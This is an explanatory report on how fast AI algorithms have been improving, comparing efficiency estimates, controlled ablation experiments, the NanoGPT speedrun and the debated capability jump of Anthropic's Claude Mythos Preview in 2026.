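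The price fell 5.3× a year on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and 11.7× a year on the mathematics questions of OTIS Mock AIME. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, is 4.7× a year, but it is based on so little data that the price might not have fallen at all.

Some of this decline has causes other than better algorithms, since companies can cut their profit margins and chips get cheaper. To remove the effect of competition, the researchers looked at open-weight models alone. Anyone can download such a model and sell access to it, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. These prices fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on the science questions and 4.7 on mathematics. Hardware costs were falling 30% a year, so the researchers divided both factors by 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43 to remove that effect. This left annual declines of 3.2× for science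 (90% interval 1.5× to 6.8×) and 3.3× for mathematics (1.4× to 7.9×).

The result depends heavily on which models the researchers included. When they used every open-weight model, instead of only those that set a new record for price or score, their estimate for the science questions was 0.85× a year after adjusting for hardware, which would mean that running a model became slightly less efficient. The interval runs from 0.4× to 1.7×, so the data are compatible with slow progress or none. The researchers suggest that many developers are aiming for something other than cheap performance on this benchmark, such as speed or other skills. If so, the 3× describes the most cost-efficient models rather than typical ones.

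Prices also fell at different rates for different levels of performance. Across all models, including closed ones, the price of reaching the highest range of science scores fell 31× a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7×. Estimates in an earlier version of the study, *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, also depended on the method. A regression on open-weight models gave 3–4× a year, but tracking the cheapest model in each range of scores gave about 12×. This version used prices per token, which don't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models write. The current prices it used were also an imperfect guide to cost, since a provider might charge more for fast responses or cut prices to attract customers.

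### New estimates in 2026

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, provides a rare record of steady improvement on one fixed task. Contributors try to train a small model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The rules fix the training data and limit the model to about 124 million active parameters, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) used the published records to estimate progress of about 1.6× a year. Nearly all the time saved came from using fewer operations rather than from running the chips more efficiently.

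That rate depends on how many years the gain covers. Contributors have made training roughly 30 times more efficient since the competition began in 2024. Gundlach spreads this gain over the seven years since GPT-2, treating the starting program as typical of 2019. Over two years, the same gain would be more than 5× a year. Including better data and better use of it raises the seven-year total to about 300×, or 2.2× a year, though the figures for GPT-2's training are rough. Some of the winning tricks probably work only for small models or in this competition.

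In February 2026, Anson Ho's best guess was that algorithms improve about 10× a year overall, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. For post-training alone, the main published rate he knows of is Anthropic's informal estimate of 3× a year, for which it gave no reasoning. Multiplying that by the 3× a year for pretraining gives 9×, close to his guess.

He supports a rate of several times a year by comparing two models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about the same training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Working backwards from the scores of GPT models gives an improvement of 2× to 5× a year. He is also uneasy about his own estimate of 10× a year. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its methods would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two designs aren't very different. He thinks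 better data and innovations that help more at large scale could explain some of this discrepancy, but he isn't sure they explain all of it.

The newest estimate, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), is a weighted average of older ones. It is meant to show how quickly AI systems become cheaper to run, so half the weight goes to the price study's 3.2×. The other half is split equally between the 2012–2023 regression, a similar study of image recognition (about 2.5× a year), and the part of the gain measured in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that doesn't depend on scale (about 1.1× a year). The result is 2.5× a year, with a range from 1.5× to 7.5×. It is lower than most recent estimates partly because two of the four sources stop in 2023 and none counts all the gains from reasoning training.

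### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Period | Held fixed | What counts as progress | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | Loss on three text collections | Pretraining methods and data | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×); wider range with updated data |
| Ho and colleagues | To late 2025 | Ability on many benchmarks | Methods and data, without known distillation | 6× (1–50×) |
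| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 2019–2025 | METR's time horizon | Whatever compute doesn't explain | 3.5× (2–40×) |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Score on an index of ten benchmarks | Methods, data, distillation and longer answers | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted average) |
| *The Price of Progress*, all models | 2024–2025 | Score on one benchmark | Cheaper answers for any reason | 5–12× |
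| *The Price of Progress*, adjusted | 2024–2025 | Score on one benchmark | Cheaper answers from open-weight models, without hardware gains | About 3× (1.4–7.9×) |
| Gundlach | 2019–2026 | Loss, model size and data | Training methods for small models | 1.6×; 2.2× with data |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's guess) | Recent years | General capability | All training methods and data | 10× (2–50×) |
| Tadepalli | 2012–2025 | Varies by source | Average of four estimates | 2.5× (1.5–7.5×) |

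The ranges aren't directly comparable. Some are 90% or 95% intervals from a single statistical fit, Ho and colleagues' range covers three different fits, and Anson Ho's range reflects his own judgement.

### Why the numbers need not agree

Developers can trade the cost of training a model against the cost of running it. Tadepalli cites an estimate that spending 10 to 100 times as much on training can make a model about ten times cheaper to run at the same performance. Developers do this by training a small model for much longer than usual. Such a model looks like a big gain in efficiency in a study of prices, but wasteful in a study of training compute. Reasoning models can have the opposite effect, since their longer answers cost more.

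Estimates also depend on whether progress is measured by loss or by benchmark scores. If a developer trains a model on thousands of mathematics problems with worked solutions, its score on a mathematics test may rise sharply while its predictions of Wikipedia articles hardly improve. Scher would count this as a large gain, but the 2012–2023 regression would show little improvement. Since developers have concentrated on skills that benchmarks measure, estimates based on scores probably exaggerate progress on other kinds of work.

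Estimates also tend to be higher when they are based on record holders rather than all models. Scher's lines follow only the model that reached each score with the least compute, which is often a small model trained with help from larger ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that better algorithms matter most for models behind the frontier, where developers use them to match older, larger models with less compute. The rate can therefore be 16× or more for catching up and much lower at the frontier.

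Estimates can also be similar without measuring the same thing. The regression gives about 3× a year, the adjusted prices give about 3×, and Dario Amodei has guessed about 4×, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the three have little to do with one another. Byrnes thinks the regression mostly reflects growing benefits from the one-time switch to the Transformer, while prices fall mainly because small models learn from ever better large ones. Amodei's figure may include work that only keeps larger clusters of chips busy. Byrnes puts improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer, at less than 10× in total, or roughly 30% a year.

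### Did algorithms start improving faster?

Estimates with recent data are mostly higher than the 3× for 2012–2023. Algorithmic progress may have sped up, but the newer studies also changed what they measured. They use benchmark scores instead of loss, and some include distillation or longer answers. Any of these changes could raise the estimate even if the underlying rate had stayed the same.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tested whether the rate of progress changed within their own data by letting it differ before and after a chosen date, trying dates from 2016 to 2020. Progress looked clearly faster after the start of 2017, around the time the Transformer appeared, but only slightly faster after the other dates. They warn that they had too little data to detect a modest change, and their data include no models after 2023, so they don't cover the period since 2025.

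The 3× and 10× a year estimates of algorithmic progress come from different methods, and none of these studies has applied a single method to enough models from both before and after 2024 to show whether the rate changed. If the rate did rise from 3× to 10× a year while compute kept growing 4× a year, effective compute would grow 40× a year instead of 12×, and overall progress would be about 48% faster (log 40 / log 12 ≈ 1.48). That would account for roughly half of the 85% speedup in Epoch AI's central estimate for the ECI, and it is within the uncertainty of that estimate.

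## What do controlled experiments show?

In a controlled experiment, researchers can change the method and keep everything else the same, which isolates the method's effect. Historical data can't cleanly separate that effect from the effect of bigger budgets.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled experiments on several of the main changes in language models between 2012 and 2023. They wanted to find the source of the 22,000× efficiency gain that the historical regression gives for that period. Apart from the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, most of the innovations they tested saved little compute.

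### Removing one innovation at a time

In their ablation experiments, Gundlach and colleagues started from a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older version, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That loss is poor, equivalent to choosing at random among 200 tokens, but every version could reach it.

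| Change | What it affects | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each part of a layer, not after it | Rescaling of signals inside the network | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of SGD | Optimizer | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | How the model represents word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | A function inside the feed-forward network | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | A simpler form of normalization | 1.09× |
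| Newer learning-rate schedules | Size of the updates over a run | Under 1.05× |

Multiplying these separate gains overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" Transformer, close to the 2017 original, with older normalization, word-order encoding, feed-forward function and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55× as efficient as the retro one, but the measured figure was only 1.33×. The researchers suggest that old parts work better with other old parts. Removing one component from a modern model therefore tends to exaggerate its importance. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because the 1.33× comes from curves fitted to many runs, and comparing individual runs gives 2.7×.

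Switching from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, including all these refinements, gave a 7.9× gain. The historical regression's estimate for the Transformer alone was about 60×.

Gundlach and colleagues relied on other researchers' results for changes that are hard to test in tiny models. They put the gain from mixture-of-experts layers at no more than 2×, and cited a study in which a poor tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) raised training costs by 68%. Even with a generous allowance of 10× for everything they hadn't tested, the total came to less than 100×, which left a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

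### Why a gain can grow with compute

The small total makes more sense if some innovations save more in larger training runs. Suppose the loss above its floor falls as C^−0.05 under an old method and C^−0.06 under a new one, with compute C measured in multiples of the amount at which the two curves cross. To match an old model trained with C, the new method needs an amount C′ such that

C′^−0.06 = C^−0.05, so C′ = C^(5/6)

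The saving is C / C′ = C^(1/6), which means no saving where the curves cross, about 3× at C = 10³ and 10× at C = 10⁶. As in Byrnes's example of the Transformer, the saving grows with C, without any further invention.

The saving also depends on which model's compute is the reference. As a function of the new model's compute, C′, it is C′^(1/5), or about 4× at C′ = 10³ and 16× at C′ = 10⁶.

To see whether real methods behave this way, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, the largest with about 29 million parameters. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design. In the revised version of the paper, the best results at each level of compute follow these curves:

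- LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^−0.067
- Retro Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 74.9 × C^−0.089
- Modern Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^−0.093

Here C is in FLOP. The two Transformers have almost the same exponent, so the refinements since 2017 barely changed how fast loss falls with compute. The LSTM's exponent is much smaller. Dividing the compute an LSTM would need by the compute of a modern Transformer with the same loss gives the following gains:

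| Transformer's training compute | Gain over an LSTM |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6× |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 37× |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 220× |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1,300× |
| 10²³ FLOP | 7,900× |

Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. Only the first two rows are near the range of the experiments.

Another change that matters more at large scale is how developers divide compute between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. With ten times as much compute, a developer would use about five times as many parameters and only twice as much text. The 2022 "Chinchilla" study by Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and text should grow about equally, roughly threefold each. Gundlach and colleagues used Chinchilla's scaling law to calculate that switching to this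 split makes almost no difference at 10²⁰ FLOP but reduces the compute needed by nearly 10× at 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

Combining these gains with the small ones, the original paper accounts for a 6,930× improvement by 2023, and its 2026 ICML abstract gives the same figure. The revised version has a central estimate of 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year. On a log scale, that is still about four-fifths of the 22,000× from the regression. Most of the improvement comes from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing.

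### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The 3,360× estimate applies at around 10²² FLOP, but the largest LSTM runs used about 10¹⁷, so it assumes that the curves stay straight over a further 100,000-fold increase in compute. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls this assumption heroic and points out that the gain might grow at a different rate at larger scales.

A modest error in the curves can also change the total greatly. Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger without changing the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total then ranged from 485× to 35,860×, or about 1.8× to 2.6× per year. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for steady progress than for any particular total.

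The total also depends on the size of the model at the end of the period. Gundlach and colleagues used the average trend among notable models, which reaches 2 × 10²³ FLOP in 2025. The largest runs used far more compute, with Kimi K2 taking about 15 times as much. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the same curves would put the Transformer's advantage above 100,000×. At a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, Gundlach calculates from the original paper's results that the gain between 2012 and 2023 was only 155×, or 1.58× a year.

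Gundlach and colleagues also used current knowledge to train an older type of model, so the comparison is not quite historical. LSTM developers used to apply dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, because they had little text and their models tended to memorise it. Gundlach and colleagues had plenty of text and turned dropout off, which improved one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. A developer in 2016 might not have done this, so the experiment may understate how much practice has improved.

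The measured gap between Transformers and LSTMs could instead be too large, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time doing the same for LSTMs. Better settings might reduce the gap or even change the LSTM's exponent. Similarly, researchers long considered SGD much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a study found that very small batches remove most of the difference.

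Evidence from other studies is mixed. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that Transformers also scale better than LSTMs on speech, but Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that several designs, including an LSTM–Transformer hybrid, scale similarly with data. The effect may also extend to more recent methods. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts layers keeps growing with compute. One estimates a 7× advantage at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, both well above the 2× that Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

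Gains that grow with scale also make the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline algorithm. If modern mixture-of-experts Transformers were scaled up at the historical rate of compute growth, with nothing else changed, their efficiency advantage over LSTMs would grow by about 63% a year. Their advantage over ordinary dense Transformers wouldn't grow at all, because the paper assumes it is a constant 2×. Both comparisons are correct, but only the second shows that the methods stayed the same.

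An old innovation can therefore keep producing benefits for years, but these don't obviously explain the speedup since 2024. Training compute has grown at a fairly steady rate since 2020, so the Transformer's advantage should have grown steadily too. Gains of this kind would accelerate only if compute grew faster or a newer innovation scaled even better.

### The NanoGPT speedrun as a public experiment

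The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small model as fast as possible, tests newer ideas under fixed conditions. Every entry uses the same data (a collection of web text called FineWeb), target loss and hardware, so contributors compete by changing the architecture, optimizer, settings or low-level code. Training times vary by chance, so checking a new record takes many repeated runs.

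Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR (2026) used Claude to help classify all 77 records by how original each idea was and where it came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, ideas that contributors had substantially adapted by 3.0, and ideas invented in the competition by 1.6. These factors multiply to roughly the total speedup.

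Fairly simple changes accounted for about 21× of the 31× speedup. Record 12, for example, cut the time by 30%, mainly by adopting a newly released attention library. The third record introduced Muon, the most influential idea to come out of the competition. Inventions were more common later, making up a third of the records after the first 20, compared with only one of the first 20. The later inventions include a new kind of attention in record 58.

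The time fell about 14-fold by record 19 in January 2025, mostly because contributors were modernizing an old-fashioned program. According to an analysis by METR (2026), it then fell another 57% by April 2026, in steps of no more than 8% each. That is a speedup of roughly 2× a year.

Invented improvements also took about eight times as much work per 1% gain as copied ones. METR calculated that each 1% improvement since January 2025 took about 16 hours of human labour, based on interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates. These estimates of working time are rough, but they fit the idea that catching up takes less work than finding something new.

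Gundlach separately breaks down the gains by kind of change, and architecture contributed the most. Using the chips more efficiently contributed only about 1.1×, perhaps because the contributors' starting program already used them well. A rough comparison with the original training of GPT-2 suggests that this kind of engineering contributed about another 2× between 2019 and 2024, though Gundlach says the true figure could be anything from negligible to fairly large.

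*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists ten changes to the model or its training that together saved about 19 seconds. The two largest, varying the batch size and changing how far back attention reaches during a run, saved about four seconds each. Six engineering changes saved about nine more seconds, three of them from a faster attention program.

AI agents shared credit with human contributors for four of the 77 records. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate and as imported or adapted, but a random selection of recent human records would have received similar ratings. One agent found that one of the program's settings had had no effect for months, which no human had noticed. The records don't show how much people guided the agents or how many attempts failed. Newer agents can do considerably more. Prime Intellect reports that Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the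 gap between the starting program and the human record on a version of the task scored by the number of training steps.

The speedrun can't show whether algorithmic progress accelerated in 2024, because the competition began that year. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) describes little speedrun progress from January to August 2025 and regular progress from September, but finds no clear sign of an overall acceleration.

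### What small experiments miss

The ablations and the speedrun both use tiny models, and gains can grow or shrink at larger scale. Speedrun techniques gave similar gains in a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and none clearly becomes much more valuable with scale, according to Gundlach. But the competition's founder says some probably won't work in larger models. The effect of better data may also depend on scale. Forethought cites a study in which removing poor text improved models trained with little compute but harmed those trained with enough of it. The 12.0× gain that Patel and Han attributed to better data also came from small runs, so it may differ for the largest models.

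In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a summary published by Epoch AI in 2025, University of Chicago researchers conclude that the biggest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A commenter on the post objected that researchers originally found the three largest advances it discusses in runs of about 10¹⁹ FLOP, which take one H100 around an hour. These were the Transformer, mixture-of-experts layers and multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. This is a good objection, because measuring a method's full benefit requires a large run but finding the method may not, particularly if researchers test it at several small sizes and extrapolate.

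Measuring loss is a further limitation, because loss misses many of the gains that show up in benchmark scores. Some important changes make training more stable or let developers spread a run over more chips, without improving efficiency. A small experiment would make these changes look nearly worthless.

Reinforcement learning is the biggest omission for the period since 2024. Forethought thinks the benefit of reinforcement learning probably grows with scale, because a weak model gets few successes to learn from. Testing reasoning training on a model the size of GPT-2 might have suggested it was useless. Nobody has published a curve of reinforcement learning's compute-equivalent gain at different amounts of compute, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer.

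### The case for larger experiments

The simplest next step would be to repeat the LSTM comparison at a larger scale. According to the curves above, a modern Transformer should match an LSTM trained with 10²¹ FLOP while using about 180 times less compute. If the gap stopped growing at 10¹⁷ FLOP, the saving would be only about 14-fold. Even a rough measurement could distinguish these predictions. One run of 10²¹ FLOP would cost under $2,000 at the price per operation of DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning, but a real study would cost much more because LSTMs run inefficiently on modern chips and would need many tuning runs.

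Anson Ho also wants experiments on better data and post-training, which the 2025 study left out. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), he and Parker Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from statistics on released models. They propose experiments that vary algorithms and training data separately, to measure how much of the improvement comes from each. Patel and Han have since done this, but only with small models, far below frontier scale.

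Their second proposal is to randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and count the useful innovations each group finds. This would test whether algorithmic progress depends on plenty of compute for experiments. Historical data are a poor guide because the companies with the most compute also tend to hire the most researchers. Random assignment would remove that problem, though a trial lasting a few months might miss ideas that take years to develop.

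They also want to know how often methods that work in small runs still work in large ones. The benefits of reinforcement learning would be particularly hard to test this way. It comes after data selection, pretraining and mid-training, each of which affects the result, and Forethought knows of no accepted measure of how well the resulting skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle everything. Testing a method at the largest scale in use means paying for a training run of that size, which only a few companies can afford.

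## Why is it hard to credit a capability jump to one method?

Without controlled experiments at the largest scale, outsiders have to infer a method's effect from the scores of released models. If a new model does much better than the last one, crediting the best-known new method can be a mistake, even when that method works.

### Several changes, few details

Developers change many things between releases, then publish one set of scores. Epoch AI points out that companies made three related changes within a few months in 2024: they used more reinforcement learning, gave models more inference compute, and had them write out their reasoning. OpenAI's o1 combined all three, so its scores can't show how much each one contributed. Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models improved faster therefore applies to the three changes together.

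Outsiders often don't know what changed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above the company's earlier models. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic was confident that the gains it could identify came from human research, without much help from AI. It withheld the details because they were "research-sensitive".

Access to the details doesn't always settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure what it showed. Anthropic had previously followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, and found that the contributions were smaller than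 claimed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

### Training towards the tests

Developers often choose to train models on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks test. Suppose a laboratory buys thousands of coding environments to train its model, and the model's coding scores rise. An index with many coding tests will rise too. If the laboratory had used the same method to train the model on legal work, the index might hardly have moved. The gain depends on both the method and the choice of tasks, but people usually credit it to the method alone.

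Tests that developers haven't trained for can help separate general improvements in methods from targeting, because general improvements should raise scores on those tests too. WeirdML is the closest to such a test, and progress on it hasn't accelerated. This is weak evidence that targeting contributed to the speedup on other tests.

The choice of tests also affects how big a jump looks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write code that exploits a software weakness. It called Mythos Preview a major advance in this skill. But *How good is Mythos?* found that the model's score on CTI-REALM-50, a Microsoft cybersecurity benchmark, was almost exactly what the earlier trend predicted. Both results can be right, because a model can improve much more at some cybersecurity tasks than at others.

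### When methods interact

Suppose method A alone makes training twice as efficient, method B alone makes it three times as efficient, and the two together make it 12 times as efficient. If the methods worked independently, the combined gain would be 2 × 3 = 6×. The remaining factor of 2 appears only when a developer uses both, so it can't be credited to either method alone.

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B | Total |
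|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 2× | 6× | 12× |
| B first, then A | 4× | 3× | 12× |
| Average of both orders, in logarithms | 2.8× | 4.2× | 12× |

The last row is a Shapley split, the kind of averaging that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used to divide credit between scale and algorithms. Because the gains multiply, the calculation averages their logarithms, which gives √(2 × 4) ≈ 2.8 for A and √(3 × 6) ≈ 4.2 for B. Ordinary averages would be 3 and 4.5, which multiply to 13.5, more than the total. The Shapley split gives each method an equal share, √2, of the factor that needs both methods.

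An equal share is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't show how much a developer would lose by removing one method. Removing A from the finished system loses a factor of 4, and removing B loses a factor of 6. Multiplying those losses gives 24×, twice the true total. Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar excess when they multiplied the gains from their ablations of the Transformer.

Comparing models before and after a change has a different bias, because it gives the newest method all the credit for gains that come from combining it with earlier ones. Reasoning training came after years of improvements in pretraining and data, and it works only if the pretrained model sometimes finds a correct solution. Comparing o1 with GPT-4o therefore credits reasoning training with a gain that also required a good pretrained model.

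Epoch AI found that versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with larger token budgets tended to show larger compute-equivalent gains over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimated benefit of the new model's training therefore depended on how many tokens it could use.

Measuring every interaction quickly becomes impractical. Two methods need four results: neither, A alone, B alone and both. Ten methods need 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

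### The bend that came before o1

Epoch AI found that record ECI scores began rising faster in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. GPT-4o, released in May, and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, set records during this faster rise, and neither was a reasoning model.

The fitting method may partly explain this puzzle. It requires the two lines to meet, so it can't represent a sudden jump. If the first reasoning models caused a jump in September, an unbroken line would have to start climbing before then to reach the new level.

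Epoch AI later fitted separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models, and these show how large this effect could be. The two lines, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. This method would therefore produce an early bend even if nothing had changed before September. Resampling the data doesn't remove the problem, because every new fit also has to be continuous. The same method applied to METR's time horizons puts the bend in October 2024, after o1-preview.

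But non-reasoning models also improved quickly that year. Part of this may be due to the starting point, since GPT-4 led by so much in 2023 that the record barely rose for almost a year afterward.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance is harder to explain. Its October 2024 version did not use long reasoning, but it had a time horizon of about 30 minutes on METR's original software tasks, compared with 22 minutes for o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 9 minutes for a version of GPT-4o released that November. Extra compute probably wasn't the main reason, since Epoch AI estimates that training the June version took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only about 30% more than GPT-4. Dario Amodei has also denied that a larger or more expensive model was used to train it, which would rule out distillation from one.

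OpenAI's InstructGPT used reinforcement learning from human preferences in January 2022, too early for that method to explain the speedup. A single secret technique is also unlikely, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all improved their models during 2024. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but without long reasoning, fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strength at software. Its timing is hard to check because the leading laboratories haven't disclosed when they began using it at scale. Better training data also fits, and could have helped both kinds of model.

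The most plausible account is that better data and post-training sped up progress somewhat during 2024, and that reasoning models then brought a jump in capabilities and faster improvement. Epoch AI's 17 record scores can't show how much each contributed.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives scores read by eye from Anthropic's chart, about 153 points for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and about 161 for Mythos Preview on 7 April. At the earlier pace of about 15.5 points a year, this eight-point rise would have taken six months instead of two. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend. That agrees with the chart, because the old trend would have accounted for a little over two of the eight points.

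Anthropic estimated that progress had become between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on where it put the break in the trend. It got the 4.3 figure by putting the break at Opus 4.6, which leaves Mythos Preview as the only later model. A jump measured over two months will always look like a steep slope, so the 4.3 figure is weak evidence of a lasting rate.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that Mythos Preview was about five times as large as earlier models, because it cost users about five times as much. Five times the compute might explain most of the jump. In the Llama models that Ho, Denain and colleagues studied, ability rose by about 8.6 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a fivefold increase would add about six points. This is only a rough check, since the AECI has a different scale and the Llama models were much smaller.

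No one outside Anthropic knows Mythos Preview's compute. Ryan Greenblatt, whom *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes, guessed about 10²⁷ FLOP. That is ten times the limit Anthropic gives for most of its 2026 models, so either Mythos Preview was an exception or his guess is too high.

Anthropic's statement about human research suggests that the company made at least one real advance in its methods. But Anthropic made the statement to explain why it didn't credit AI assistance with the speedup. It didn't say how much of the gain came from new methods and how much from a larger training run, and its researchers could have contributed to both.

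Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. When it removed groups of benchmarks to test this, the measured speedup stayed fairly stable. But most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure the new model precisely, so its error bars were large.

One outside estimate puts Mythos Preview at about 161 points on Epoch AI's public scale, close to the industry trend of 159.6 for early April, so there seems to be no jump. But a reader of Todd's article pointed out that the estimate is converted from Anthropic's own scores, so it isn't an independent measurement.

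The conversion suggests another explanation, that Anthropic was catching up. On the public ECI, Claude Opus 4.5 was about four points below the industry trend in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 was about two points below it in February 2026. A model that only reached the trend would look like a jump compared with Anthropic's earlier models. *How good is Mythos?* also finds Mythos Preview tied with GPT-5.5 on the security evaluations they share, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Two companies reaching the same level so close together points more to a shared cause, such as larger or better pretraining runs, than to one company's secret method. Greenblatt suspected such a cause at both companies.

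### What later models showed

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and scored close to Anthropic's old trend. If a method that works at every model size had caused Mythos's jump, Opus 4.7 might have gained from it too. This is only weak evidence that Mythos's larger size caused the jump, because Anthropic may have finished most of the work on Opus 4.7 before it could use such a method.

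By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 161.6 on the public ECI, less than a point below Claude Fable 5's record. Opus models are smaller than Mythos models, so size alone can't account for this score. Anthropic may have applied the same improvements to a smaller model, or trained Opus 5 partly on a larger model's outputs, but the scores don't show which.

Later AECI scores make both a fluke and a single jump less likely. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) reports a score of 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, and 186.3 for an internal model.

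| If Mythos Preview had been | Expected AECI in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A fluke, followed by a return to the old trend | 165 |
| A single jump, followed by progress at the old pace | 170 |
| Actual score of Fable 5.2 | 179.4 |

From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, the score rose about 31 points a year, twice the old pace. Someone read the starting score off a chart, and Anthropic may have recalculated the index since then, but a gap of nine points is hard to dismiss. The faster rise fits dprkay's reading of a jump followed by a steeper slope. METR also concluded that Anthropic's progress over the whole year had roughly doubled in pace, though its estimates ranged from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

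A larger model and some catching up probably best explain the size of the April jump, but they don't explain why progress stayed fast afterwards.

### What a laboratory could disclose

A developer could make its next jump much easier to explain without publishing its recipe:

| Disclosure | What it would separate |
|---|---|
| Training compute of the old and new models, by stage | A larger model from a better method |
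| Scores of the same model before and after reinforcement learning | Pretraining from post-training |
| Scores at several fixed token budgets | Better training from longer answers |
| Every benchmark score, with a note of which tests resemble the training tasks | General ability from targeting |
| Test runs with each group of changes switched on and off | The methods from one another |

The last item would be the most informative. A laboratory could put its changes into three groups, such as data, pretraining methods and reinforcement learning, and train a small model with every combination of them, which takes 2³ = 8 runs. If each run used 1% of the new model's training compute, all eight would use 8%. Repeating the set at a second, smaller size would show whether the gains and their interactions grow with scale.

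Anthropic told METR that its redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. The results of these runs would reveal much less than a description of the methods. A competitor who read "Group A gave 2× alone and 4× with group B" would learn that an improvement exists but not how to make it. An outside reviewer such as METR could inspect the details privately and confirm that the runs tested the changes in the released model.

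## What do the laboratories' pretraining loss curves show?

OpenAI and Anthropic long kept their models' pretraining loss secret, but both published it in late 2026. Outsiders can now separate progress in pretraining from other progress. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a fall in it has to come from pretraining, through a larger run, better data or better methods.

### Two codebases, two scales

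Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761, but Anthropic's loss may be lower only because its code is easier to predict.

The units can differ too, because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a model's −ln *p* adds up to 60 over a file. Its loss is 0.75 if the file has 80 tokens, but 1.0 if a different tokenizer splits the same file into 60. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this.

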